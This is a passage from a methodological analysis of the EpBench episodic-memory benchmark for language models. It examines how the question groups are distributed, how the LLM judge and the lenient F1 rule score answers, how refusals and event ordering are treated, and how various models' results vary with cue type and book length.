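| Date and content | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Place and content | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Character and content | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Place and character | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | – |
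| Place, character and content | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | – | – |
| Date with a place or a character | 9 | 5 | 5 | – | – | – |
| **All questions, long book** | 36 | 180 | 180 | 108 | 128 | 90 |
| **All questions, short book** | 36 | 180 | 180 | 72 | 24 | 0 |

Some cells have fewer questions than intended because the book has too few suitable items. For example, only three characters appear in exactly two events, so each of the nine templates that use a character as the cue has three questions in that group.

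Some cells are empty because the rules against clashes prevent the nine templates in the last row of cues from having more than one matching event. The others are empty by chance. Even the most likely character and the most likely content each have only a 10% chance of being drawn, so about two of 200 events should have both (200 × 0.1 × 0.1), and six would be very unusual. The expected number of events with a particular place, character and content is at most 0.2. In the short book, no cue fits more than three events, so the last group is empty for every template.

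These gaps limit which comparisons the results can support. All 90 questions with six or more matching events use a single detail as their cue, so EpBench does not test how models handle a cue that combines details and matches many events. Half of those 90 use a character as the cue, because all six templates about time order start from a character. Huet and colleagues report those six templates separately in their main results, which leaves 548 questions on simple recall.

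The kinds of retrieved detail are also unevenly spread over the groups. Among the 548 questions, 73 that ask for dates have two or more matching events, compared with 51 that ask for contents. If models do worse on questions with more matching events, an overall average will make dates look harder to retrieve than they are.

The overall averages for the two books are also hard to compare, because questions with no matching event or only one make up 79% of the short book's set and 52% of the long book's. Comparisons within a group avoid this problem, but each template has only five questions per group, so one more right or wrong answer can change its average in that group by 20 percentage points.

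## How are free-form answers scored, and what can the score hide?

EpBench's answer key is a list of dates, places, names or event types, but a model may reply with a sentence or several paragraphs. A program that looked for exact matches would reject "Theater Performance" where the key has "Theater Show". Huet and colleagues therefore have another language model, the judge, compare each answer with the key. A formula then turns the judge's output into a score between 0 and 1.

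### What the judge does

The judge receives the kind of detail requested (such as dates), the correct items and the model's answer. It lists every distinct item in the answer that is relevant to that kind of detail. It also gives each correct item a matching score: 1 if the answer contains it, even in other words, 0.5 if the answer contains something related but not clearly the same, and 0 if the item is missing.

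The judge has access to neither the question nor the book. It can still identify a correct item, but it can't determine whether an extra name belongs to a minor character who was present, the protagonist of some other event or nobody in the story.

### Precision, recall and lenient F1

Precision is the share of items in an answer that are correct. Recall is the share of the correct items that the answer contains. If a character appears on nine dates and a model gives only one of them, its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/9. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either is low.

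Let S be the sum of the matching scores, G the number of correct items, L the number of items the judge listed and P the number of predictions that the formula counts. Then

precision = S / P, recall = S / G, F1 = 2S / (P + G)

A strict score counts every listed item, so P = L. EpBench's main score, lenient F1, uses

P = min(L, G) if G > 0, and P = L if G = 0

Huet and colleagues call the result an optimistic bound and give three reasons for the leniency. When a question asks for a full account of an event, the answer key has one item, the whole chapter, but the judge may split a good answer into many details. A question about a character's latest activity also has one correct item, but a model may describe the activity step by step. When a question asks for protagonists, a model may add minor characters who were present.

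GPT-4o-mini's answer about Snug Harbor Cultural Center shows why some leniency is needed. The correct answer was "Tech Hackathon", and the judge listed five items from the model's answer: the hackathon, the gathering of developers, the projects, the solutions and the presentations. All five describe the correct event, so the lenient F1 is 1, but a strict F1 would be 0.33.

The lenient rule can also hide real errors. When asked for the protagonists at burlesque performances, a model answered with Julian Ross, Samuel Parker, Sofia Ramos and "Isaiah", without a last name. The correct names are Ross, Ramos and Isaiah Bennett. The judge gave Ross and Ramos 1 each and Bennett 0.5, so S = 2.5. EpBench's rule counts three predictions instead of four, so the wrong answer, Parker, doesn't lower the score. Precision and recall are both 2.5/3, and F1 is 0.83. Counting all four predictions lowers precision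 to 2.5/4 and F1 to 0.71.

Suppose a model answered the same question by naming all 34 main characters in the book. The answer would include all three correct names, but the rule would count only three predictions, so the lenient F1 would be 1.0. The strict F1, which counts all 34 names, would be 2 × 3 / (34 + 3) = 0.16.

| Answer | Correct items | Items listed | Sum of matching scores | Lenient F1 | Strict F1 |
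|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackathon at Snug Harbor | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Burlesque performers | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| All 34 main characters (hypothetical) | 3 | 34 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Events at One World Trade Center | 13 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Once an answer has at least as many items as the key, lenient F1 equals recall, and further wrong items do not lower the score. In shorter answers, a wrong item still lowers it. The last row is a real answer with six numbered items, one of them an astronomy show that never took place there. Because the key has 13 items, more than the answer lists, the lenient rule makes no difference to its score.

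The rule is therefore most lenient when the answer key is short. If only one event matches, a model can add a wrong item to the right one without losing any score, but if 13 items are correct, it has to list 13 before it can add a wrong one without penalty. Part of any gap in scores between questions with one matching event and questions with many could come from this rule rather than from recall. Huet and colleagues point out that the rule is easy to change because the judge has already listed the items, but the F1 scores they report use the lenient rule.

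*DeepSearchQA* (2026), a test for AI research agents, counts an answer as fully correct only if it contains every correct item and nothing else. It puts complete lists with wrong additions in a separate category, "Correct with Extraneous Answers". A scorer for EpBench could penalise extra names that belong to main characters, since the record shows which events each of them attended, but it would still not penalise extra minor characters.

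### Refusals

When no event fits the cue, the answer key is empty. The judge is instructed to return an empty list if the answer contains a negative statement, such as a claim that the text has no such information. On these questions, an empty list scores 1 and any other list scores 0. The same negative answer scores 0 on a question that has matching events.

A model can do well on questions that have a matching event by doing badly on those that have none, or the reverse. Among the simple recall questions on the long book, 398 have at least one matching event and 150 have none. A model that refused every question would average 0.27 (150/548). A model that always listed every date, place, character or event type in the book would score 0 on the absent-event questions and 1 on nearly all the others, for an average of about 0.73. GPT-4o averaged roughly the same, about 0.71, with the whole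 book in context. The score on absent-event questions can distinguish a model that remembers events from one that lists everything, which an overall average can't do.

Two of the tested models come close to these extremes. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 0.97 on absent events in the long book and 0.05 on questions with one matching event, which suggests it refused nearly everything. The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored 0.00 and 0.83 on the same two sets of questions. Its training questions all had answers, so it had no examples of when to refuse.

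Hedged answers are harder to classify. In one question about an absent event, GPT-4o was asked where the chess championship events of April 9, 2026 took place. It named two places but added that the text did not explicitly mention a chess championship. Read literally, the judge's instructions would make this a refusal and therefore correct, but Huet and colleagues count it among GPT-4o's 24 errors on absent events. The burlesque answer also contains a negative statement ("Last name not provided"), and the judge still gave credit for its names, so it evidently did not apply the instruction literally every time.

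This matters most for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When it had the whole book in context, it often followed its answer with invented conversation between a human and an assistant. Huet and colleagues found such text in 342 of 685 responses and scored all of it along with the answer. In one response, the invented assistant repeats "I do not have any further response" many times. A judge could read that line as a refusal and discard a correct answer before it. This may partly explain why Claude scored 0.92 on questions about absent events but only 0.35 on questions with one matching event.

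### Partial credit

Half marks are reasonable for some answers. "Isaiah" is probably Isaiah Bennett, and a model that names Bethpage State Park instead of Bethpage Black Course has at least found the right area. Half marks make less sense for dates. When asked for the latest date on which Jackson Ramos appears, a model answered September 3, 2026. The correct date is September 22, and the judge gave 0.5 because the month and year matched. But the match was a coincidence, because Ramos has no event on September 3. The model either gave Ramos someone else's date, which is a binding error, or made one up.

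An explicit tolerance would be easier to defend. *QO-Bench* (2026), which asks questions about events reported in articles, accepts dates within seven days of the correct one. September 3 would fall well outside that range. Scoring the same answers with exact dates changed the recall figures but not the ranking of the methods.

Partial scores are rare in EpBench. On the long book, Huet and colleagues report a share of 4% with GPT-4o and 8% with GPT-4o-mini. If these are all half marks, changing each one to 0 or 1 would move the average matching score by at most 0.02 for GPT-4o and 0.04 for GPT-4o-mini. How surplus items and refusals are treated can change a score far more.

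### How reliable are judges on lists?

Huet and colleagues say the judge simply compares meanings rather than assessing answers subjectively. They support this with worked examples but do not report how often the judge agrees with human graders.

Later research on similar tasks suggests that a model judge can match items fairly reliably. *ListQA* (2026), a test that asks models for lists of facts, had people grade 3,313 items from 571 answers by three models. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with them on 92.8% of the items. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.793. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 65% of the items. The judge's F1 scores correlated with the human graders' scores at 0.965 and were slightly lower.

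Judges seem less dependable at recognising refusals. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) compared a GPT-4o-mini judge with a human annotator on 100 answers to unanswerable questions. They agreed on 84. Of the other 16, ten were labelled refusals only by the judge and six only by the human, so the judge counted four more refusals than the human did. A bias of that size would add 0.04 to a score on absent-event questions. It would matter little when comparing a model that scores 0.97 with one that scores 0.51, but it could reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

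Scoring can also rely less on the judge. In *KnowledgeBerg* (2026), a test of how completely models can list the members of a set, a program first matches the items it can by fixed rules, and the judge scores only the rest. Each item in the answer can match at most one correct item. This procedure would suit EpBench, where dates, places and full names have a fixed form and only the event types need much interpretation. The one-to-one rule would also prevent a vague answer such as "an exhibition" from earning credit for two different exhibitions at the same place.

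### Scoring the order of events

F1 ignores order, so the questions that ask for a chronological list need a second measure. EpBench uses Kendall's tau, which compares two orderings of the same items pair by pair. If C pairs are in the right order and D pairs are in the wrong order, then for n items

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

For example, the first three dates on which Ramos appears are June 14, 2025, February 27, 2026 and April 9, 2026. A model that swaps the last two has two pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. The correct order gives 1 and the reverse order gives −1, and these are the only possible values when there are just two dates.

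Huet and colleagues compute tau only when the key has at least two items and the answer contains all of them, to measure ordering separately from recall. *Wontopos Tablet 2* (2026), a report on a memory system, describes a test scored without this requirement. The test asked for ten items in order, and the system listed ten individual events while the key had ten broader topics. Both lists were chronological, but the matching step failed to pair them. The scoring ranked unpaired items last, and the correlation fell below that of a random order. EpBench avoids this problem, but few answers qualify. No model gave a complete list for more than 18% of the chronological questions on the long book.

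EpBench's matching step can also hide an ordering error. A judge assigns each item in the answer to the first unmatched correct item that it fits, even if an exact match comes later in the key. Suppose the key is an ice sculpture exhibition, a theater show, a parkour workshop and a theater performance, in that order. If a model swaps the show and the performance, the judge can match "theater performance" to the show and "theater show" to the performance, which gives a tau of 1 although the order is wrong. This is likely to happen only with event types, since two dates can't be near-synonyms.

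### Changes in later work

Other researchers have since scored EpBench differently, so their numbers are not always comparable with the original ones. Rajesh and colleagues state that they strictly follow EpBench's procedure for extracting answers, but their results can't come from the lenient formula. That formula never counts more predictions than there are correct items, so precision can't be lower than recall. On questions with one matching event, their memory system has a precision of 0.755 and a recall of 0.863. They must have counted at least some of the surplus items, which makes their F1 stricter than the original.

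*CAST* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a memory system on three of the short books and reported an F1 score and a single rating from a judge. The rating combines accuracy, relevance and completeness, so it doesn't show whether a model lost marks for missing an event or for adding one. The paper averaged five runs of each method, which reduces the effect of chance variation.

*LMEB* (2026) avoids free-form answers. It uses EpBench's questions to test whether embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for searching, retrieve the relevant events. This removes the judge and its errors, but it doesn't measure whether a model can find the right answer in the retrieved text.

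## How well do models answer questions by time, place, entity and content?

The most recent published scores for models reading the whole EpBench book are for models from early 2025. Tan and colleagues list simple-recall scores for 13 models that had the 200-chapter book in context. The best two, both from Google, scored 0.708. No published results appear to cover the leading models of late 2026. Later papers, such as *LMEB* and those by Ma and colleagues, mostly use EpBench to compare memory systems or search methods.

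| Model | Developer | Simple recall, long book |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Pro | Google | 0.708 |
| Gemini 2 Flash Thinking | Google | 0.708 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.670 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 0.600 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | Google | 0.596 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 0.572 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 0.504 |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 0.492 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | 0.470 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.470 |
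| o3-mini | OpenAI | 0.424 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.384 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 0.300 |

For the six models that Huet and colleagues also tested, this score equals the average of their results for five groups of questions, sorted by the number of matching events (zero, one, two, three to five, and six or more). Questions with no matching event therefore count for a fifth of the score, and a model that refused every question would get 0.20.

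OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and both scored well below GPT-4o. Tan and colleagues don't give these models' results for each group, but we can calculate limits from the averages. o1 averaged 0.384 across the five groups, so its scores add up to 1.92. Its average on the four groups that have an answer is therefore at most 0.48, and it would reach that only if it scored 0 on absent events. GPT-4o averaged 0.63 on the same four groups. The limit for o3-mini is 0.53, so it also did worse than GPT-4o on questions with an answer. However, Gemini 2 Flash Thinking did much better than Gemini 2 Flash, so reasoning was not always a handicap.

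### Scores by number of matching events

Huet and colleagues published the first results in January 2025, for models released in 2024. The table gives lenient F1 for simple recall with the whole book in context. Each cell lists the score for the short book (about 10,000 tokens), then the long book (about 100,000). No cue in the short book fits six or more events.

| Model | No event | 1 event | 2 events | 3–5 events | 6+ events |
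|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 → 0.84 | 0.96 → 0.81 | 0.93 → 0.60 | 0.88 → 0.57 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.53 → 0.51 | 0.92 → 0.54 | 0.87 → 0.44 | 0.89 → 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.91 → 0.80 | 0.95 → 0.49 | 0.89 → 0.38 | 0.83 → 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.74 → 0.39 | 0.59 → 0.37 | 0.65 → 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.98 → 0.92 | 0.94 → 0.35 | 0.73 → 0.35 | 0.73 → 0.32 | 0.41 |
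| o1-mini | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.94 → 0.05 | 0.90 → 0.12 | 0.93 → 0.12 | 0.24 |

On the short book, most of these models scored close to the maximum on questions about one event. On the long book, only GPT-4o stayed above 0.55 on such questions, and its score dropped to 0.60 when a second event matched.

On the long book, only GPT-4o clearly shows the consistent decline that Huet and colleagues describe for all models once two or more events match a question. Claude 3 Haiku's scores hardly change between one matching event and six or more, and o1-mini's scores rise.

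A flat F1 can still hide a fall in recall, because F1 gives incomplete lists more than their share of credit. A model that finds half of the correct items and adds nothing wrong has a recall of 0.50 but an F1 of 0.67. Suppose a model finds each matching event independently with probability p and never adds a wrong item. Its expected F1 is p when one event matches, and

p² + 2p(1 − p) × 2/3

when two match. If GPT-4o had found each event with probability 0.81 in both cases, its F1 would have risen from 0.81 to 0.86. It fell to 0.60 instead, which corresponds to p ≈ 0.52. GPT-4o was therefore much less likely to find a given event when the cue also fitted another one.

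A later run by Rajesh and colleagues supports this estimate. They also gave GPT-4o the whole book, but reported precision and recall separately. Recall fell from 0.78 with one matching event to 0.53 with two, 0.42 with three to five and 0.23 with six or more. If a character appears on nine dates, a recall of 0.23 means finding about two of them. Precision stayed between 0.70 and 0.81, so what GPT-4o did list was about as accurate when many events matched as when few did.

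The two runs are not directly comparable, because Rajesh and colleagues added 30 questions about time order to the 60 simple ones and scored extra items more strictly. Those differences probably don't explain the whole gap for six or more events. The earlier run's average F1 of 0.53 requires an average recall of at least 0.36. If GPT-4o had matched that recall on the simple questions and scored zero on the other 30, its average recall would have been at least 0.24, slightly above the 0.23 that Rajesh and colleagues measured. Either GPT-4o found fewer events in the later run or the judge accepted fewer of its answers.

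### Two distorted sets of results

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the long book are a poor guide to its memory because about half of its answers contain invented dialogue. When asked where a character called Brooklyn Sanders was last seen, for example, Claude replied that the story mentioned no such person. It then invented an apology from the user, who had supposedly meant Brooklyn Ross, and gave a place and a date for Ross. The invented conversation continued for more than 320 exchanges.

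The invented turns could raise a score as well as lower it. Huet and colleagues could have cut each answer at the first invented turn and scored it again, but they report scores only for the full answers. The same model scored 0.94 on questions about one event in the short book, and 0.59 on the long book when it received only selected paragraphs. Its score of 0.35 when given the whole long book is therefore probably due at least partly to the invented turns.

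The other misleading result is o1-mini's 0.97 on absent events, the best of any model in the first study. o1-mini scored only 0.05 on questions about a single event, so the 0.97 doesn't show that it knew which events were missing. On the short book, it scored 0.97 on absent events and 0.94 on single ones, so it could tell the two apart. It lost this ability somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, but Huet and colleagues didn't test a New York book of intermediate length that would show where.

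### Text length, matching events and combined cues

GPT-4o's lower scores on the long book could come from the amount of text, the number of matching events or the number of details in the cue. Huet and colleagues broke down its results finely enough to compare these explanations. The short-book figures in the table below are averages of their scores for each kind of cue, weighted by the number of questions.

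| Details in the cue | 1 event, short book | 1 event, long book | 2 events, short book | 2 events, long book | 3–5 events, long book | 6+ events, long book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Two | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.52 | – |
| Three | 1.00 | 0.80 | – | 0.42 | – | – |
| Four | 0.93 | 0.70 | – | – | – | – |

GPT-4o scored 0.96 on both books when the cue was a single detail that matched one event, even though one book was ten times as long as the other. Its overall score on questions about one event fell from 0.96 on the shorter book to 0.81 on the longer one, entirely because of cues with two or more details.

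When a cue gave one detail and matched two events, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.95 on the short book to 0.68 on the long one. Within the long book, its score for cues with one detail also fell as more events matched, from 0.96 to 0.68, 0.60 and 0.53. This second drop is the best evidence of cue overload in the original results, because the book and the number of details stay the same.

Questions that combined cues were also harder on the long book when only one event matched. GPT-4o scored 0.96 with one detail in the cue and 0.68 with two. Average scores were higher for more specific questions, and Huet and colleagues suggest this is because such questions match fewer events.

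The gap of 0.28 between these two averages is very unlikely to be due to chance, because it is more than four times its standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in an estimate. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. Each average covers 60 questions, and the standard deviations are 0.19 and 0.47, so the standard errors are 0.025 and 0.061. The standard error of the gap is therefore √(0.025² + 0.061²) ≈ 0.066.

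The likely reason is interference from events that match only part of the cue. When a cue has one detail and one matching event, that detail appears in no other event in the book, so a model that finds the name or date has found the right chapter. When a cue combines details, each one can also appear in many other events. Because the draws strongly favour certain items, a randomly chosen event in the long book shares its character with about ten others. To answer where that character was on a certain date, the model has to reject those other events. The short book has far fewer partly matching events, which would explain why adding a second detail did not lower GPT-4o's performance there.

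The number of details in a cue is therefore confounded with how common those details are. A cleaner test would compare combined cues made of rare details with combined cues made of common ones.

The scores also don't fall steadily with each added detail. With one matching event, GPT-4o answered 4 of 10 questions correctly when the cue was a date and a place. When the cue also included the character or the type of event, it answered 8 of 10. The extra detail may have helped GPT-4o find the right chapter, even though the date and place were enough to identify the event. With samples this small, the difference could also be due to chance.

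The effect of text length is also hard to isolate, because every chapter of the long book is about an event, so adding text also adds events that a model could confuse with the right one. To measure the effect of length alone, Huet and colleagues would have to pad the short book with chapters that share no dates, places, characters or contents with the questions.

Length seems to have hurt the other models' scores more directly. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.92 on questions about one event in the short book. In the long book, it scored about 0.65 even when the cue was a single detail that matched one event. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 are 0.95 and about 0.60.

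### Is time the hardest cue?

Huet and colleagues report that performance falls as the cue changes from content to place to time. The table shows GPT-4o's scores on the long book, with the number of questions in parentheses. The upper half covers questions that give a single detail as the cue, and the lower half groups all simple questions by the kind of information they ask for.

| Detail and its role | 1 event | 2 events | 3–5 events | 6+ events |
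|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date as the cue | 1.00 (15) | 0.65 (12) | 0.54 (15) | 0.47 (15) |
| Place as the cue | 0.93 (15) | 0.79 (15) | 0.61 (15) | 0.50 (15) |
| Character as the cue | 0.97 (15) | 0.56 (9) | 0.61 (15) | 0.59 (15) |
| Content as the cue | 0.93 (15) | 0.65 (12) | 0.65 (15) | 0.56 (15) |
| Dates to retrieve | 0.86 (35) | 0.60 (29) | 0.55 (29) | 0.50 (15) |
| Places to retrieve | 0.80 (35) | 0.55 (21) | 0.53 (25) | 0.51 (15) |
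| Characters to retrieve | 0.83 (35) | 0.63 (23) | 0.59 (25) | 0.55 (15) |
| Contents to retrieve | 0.77 (35) | 0.60 (17) | 0.63 (19) | 0.56 (15) |

Dates are the strongest cue when only one event matches, and GPT-4o answered all 15 of these questions correctly. When two events match, place is the strongest cue, and dates and contents are tied. Dates are the weakest cue when three or more events match. The order that Huet and colleagues describe appears only in the last two columns.

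The gaps in those columns are also small for samples of 15. With six or more events, dates scored 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.09, so the standard error is 0.09/√15 ≈ 0.023. Contents scored 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so the standard error is 0.041. The difference of 0.09 has a standard error of √(0.023² + 0.041²) ≈ 0.047, which makes the gap 1.9 standard errors. Researchers usually look for about two before calling a difference significant, and for more when they compare several pairs, of which this column alone has six. With three to five events, the gap between dates and contents is 1.5 standard errors. Averaging the two columns gives the strongest support for the claim, a gap of 0.10, or 2.3 standard errors.

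Even that figure is too generous, because the calculation treats the questions as independent. The 12 questions about dates with two matching events cover only four dates, each used in three templates, so GPT-4o can lose marks on three questions if it has trouble with one date. This happened with the questions about absent events. When the only cue was a date, GPT-4o made three errors, all about August 24, 2024.

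Results from the other models only partly support the claim. Huet and colleagues plot scores by cue for every model, rounded to one decimal place. For questions about one event, the average score across the six models that read the whole long book was about 0.65 with a content cue, 0.57 with a date, 0.47 with a character and 0.45 with a place. With two matching events, content was again highest (0.52), and the other three were between 0.38 and 0.42. Content cues may therefore be somewhat easier, but dates were no harder than places. The full order, with content easiest, then place, then time, is much clearer in the RAG runs, so it probably has more to do with the search step than with reading.

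Content may be the easiest cue because it recurs throughout a chapter, while the full date appears only once. A chapter about a parkour workshop, for example, usually mentions obstacles, jumps and instructors many times, so a model has many places to recognise the subject.

Huet and colleagues write that it is unclear whether people are better at remembering when or where something happened. *EMemBench* (2026) gives some evidence from a different kind of test. People played through a game and then answered questions about what had happened, first from memory and then with the written record that a model would receive. From memory, they answered 49% of the temporal questions and 17% of the spatial ones correctly. With the record, they answered 76% and 55% correctly. These question categories differ from EpBench's cues, and the temporal questions may have been easier to guess, but the results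 give no reason to expect that time is harder than place in general.

### What the question asks for

GPT-4o's scores varied little with the kind of information requested. When the cue matched one event, the widest gap was 0.09, between dates and contents, or about one standard error. When it matched six or more, the widest gap was 0.06, or 1.2 standard errors. Huet and colleagues suggest that characters are the easiest to retrieve, especially when the cue matches one event or none, but with one matching event GPT-4o scored slightly higher on dates (0.86) than on characters (0.83).

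On absent events, scores were clearly higher for questions about characters than for questions about places (0.94 and 0.69), but the cues may explain the difference. Simple questions of each type have seven templates, four of which include a date in the cue. Four of the place templates supply a character, which the character templates never do. Most of GPT-4o's errors with absent events that recombined details from the book were on questions involving characters.

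The same overlap between cue and answer affects the rest of the lower half of the table. Those rows include combined cues, so their scores for one event are lower than those in the upper half. A test of whether dates are harder to retrieve than places needs the same cues for both, and EpBench has such pairs of questions. With a character as the only cue, GPT-4o scored 0.75 on the dates of that character's events and 0.72 on their places, averaged over all groups. With a type of event as the cue, it scored 0.76 on dates and 0.70 on places. Each figure covers 23 or 24 questions, with standard deviations between 0.24 and 0.37, so neither difference is meaningful.

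### Books with other authors, events and settings

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the main books, so Claude models might have an advantage on them. Huet and colleagues checked this by testing four models on a short book that GPT-4o had written from the same list of events.

| Model | 1 event, Claude's book | 1 event, GPT-4o's book | 2 events, Claude's book | 2 events, GPT-4o's book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
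| GPT-4o | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

When there was an event to find, all four models did worse on the book written by GPT-4o than on Claude's, so the GPT models had no simple advantage on text from their own family. GPT-4o's book is about 40% longer, which may have made it harder. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell far more than the others' on questions about one event. GPT-4o was significantly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its own book (p < 0.01) but not on Claude's (p = 0.11). A ranking of models from different developers should therefore use books by more than one author.

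Some models did much better on odd events than on realistic ones. On questions about one event in the long book, GPT-4o scored 0.91 when the event was odd and 0.74 when it was realistic, a gap of three standard errors. Claude 3 Haiku also did better on odd events (0.51 against 0.32). Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse (0.29 against 0.39), but its invented dialogue makes its scores hard to interpret. Oddness may not be the cause of these differences, because Huet and colleagues didn't vary it on its own. The odd events also involve different places and activities, and the two sets of questions may use different cues.

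For the news and science-fiction books, they tested only GPT-4o. The table compares its scores on the long versions with those for New York.

| Long book | Tokens | No event | 1 event | 2 events | 3–5 events | 6+ events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 103,000 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| World news | 69,000 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Science fiction | 89,000 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

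On the short versions, GPT-4o scored 0.99 in both new settings when one event matched, and 0.89 (news) and 0.94 (science fiction) when two matched. The gap between short and long books therefore appears in all three settings.

The news book is a third shorter than the New York book but has about as many events, and GPT-4o did no better on it when three or more events matched a question. This fits the idea that competing events cause more of the difficulty than the number of tokens does, but the evidence is weak because the two books also differ in style, subject and chapter length.

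## Can models name the latest event and put events in order?

Questions about time can test three different abilities. To say when the carnival in Central Park took place, a model only has to find the right chapter and copy its date. To say which of two events happened later, it has to compare their dates. To say which of two passages comes first in the book, it has to know their positions in the text, regardless of their dates. Most novels tell events largely in the order they happen, so they are poor tests for distinguishing the last two abilities.

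In EpBench, the order of the chapters is unrelated to the order of their dates, because Huet and colleagues left the chapters in the random order in which they drew the events. Chapter 2 is set in September 2026, while a chapter about two thirds of the way through the book is set on May 7, 2024. If a character appeared only in these two chapters, the last chapter to mention them would be set in 2024, but their latest event would be the one in 2026. If the chapters were in date order, a model could find any character's latest event by looking for the last chapter that contains their name.

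### Naming the latest event

The table covers the six templates about time order, three on a character's latest event and three on the full chronological list. The results are for characters with at least two events in the long book. Huet and colleagues published the percentages and the average Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a list in the right order and −1 for a reversed one. The number of complete lists is inferred from their tables.

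| Model | Access to the book | Latest event correct | Complete lists | Implied number of complete lists | Average tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Whole book | 36% | 10% | 4 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Whole book | 26% | 0% | 0 | – |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Whole book | 19% | 5% | 2 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Whole book | 18% | 3% | 1 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole book | 13% | 8% | 3 | 0.33 |
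| o1-mini | Whole book | 5% | 0% | 0 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | RAG | 36% | 13% | 5 | 0.93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | RAG | 31% | 13% | 5 | 0.60 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | RAG | 23% | 18% | 7 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | RAG | 23% | 10% | 4 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Fine-tuning | 23% | 0% | 0 | – |

Each of these templates has 3 + 5 + 5 = 13 questions about characters with two, three to five, and six or more events, respectively, which implies 39 questions about the latest event and 39 about the full order. The percentages fit this count, since 36% is 14 out of 39 and 18% is 7 out of 39. The one exception is Claude 3 Haiku's 19%, which no whole number out of 39 produces, so a few of its answers may be missing.

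Even 36% is not far above what a very simple strategy would earn. Suppose a model finds one of the character's events at random and reports it as the latest. If the character has n events, the answer is right with probability 1/n. No cue in the questions fits more than 17 events, so the expected score is

(3 × 1/2 + 5a + 5b) / 13

where a is between 1/5 and 1/3 and b is between 1/17 and 1/6. This gives between 21% and 31%. A model that always named the last-mentioned event would do about as well, because the order of the chapters has nothing to do with their dates. With only 39 questions, a score of 36% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so it is hard to be sure that even the best models beat this baseline.

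The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini seems to do little more than this. It was trained only on questions about single events, and it named the latest event 23% of the time but never produced a complete list.

GPT-4o's score has another possible explanation, which is more flattering. A model that compares dates correctly will name the latest event whenever that event is among the ones it has found. Weighting GPT-4o's recall in the later run by Rajesh and colleagues by the number of questions in each group gives

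(3 × 0.53 + 5 × 0.42 + 5 × 0.23) / 13 ≈ 0.37

which is almost exactly the score it got. Its mistakes could therefore all come from missing events, with no errors in comparing dates. The calculation is rough, since the recall figures come from a separate run and cover other kinds of question too. But it suggests that a low score on the latest event is weak evidence of trouble with time.

### What the tau values rest on

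Missing events also explain most of the incomplete lists. If GPT-4o found each event independently with the same probabilities, it would complete about 28% of the lists with two events (0.53²), very few of those with three to five, and almost none of the longer ones. That would be about three complete lists out of 39, close to the four that GPT-4o produced.

Only complete lists get a tau, so each average is based on one to seven answers. The two perfect averages of 1.00 come from one answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two by Claude 3 Haiku. A model that ordered two events at random would get a single list right half the time and two such lists right a quarter of the time.

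The averages support these counts. GPT-4o's 0.50 matches three lists in the right order and one two-item list in reverse, (3 − 1)/4. Claude 3 Haiku's 0.43 with RAG fits five correct lists and two reversed pairs, (5 − 2)/7. One more correctly ordered pair would have raised GPT-4o's average to 1.00, and one more reversed pair would have lowered it to 0.

There is too little data to support Huet and colleagues' conclusion that models often fail to order events correctly even after retrieving them. Guessing would put at least three of four pairs in the right order about 31% of the time, so GPT-4o's result doesn't show that it can order events either. It would help to compute tau for every answer with at least two correct items, ignoring the missing ones, because this would use many more of the answers while still separating ordering from recall.

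### Does shuffling the chapters make recall harder?

To see whether the shuffled order matters, Huet and colleagues sorted the short book's chapters by date and tested four models on the sorted version. The chapters and questions stayed the same. Each cell gives the average lenient F1 for the shuffled book, then for the sorted one.

| Model | 1 event | 2 events | 3–5 events | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
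| GPT-4o | 0.96 → 0.95 | 0.93 → 0.96 | 0.88 → 0.95 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.87 → 0.89 | 0.89 → 0.80 | 0.23 |
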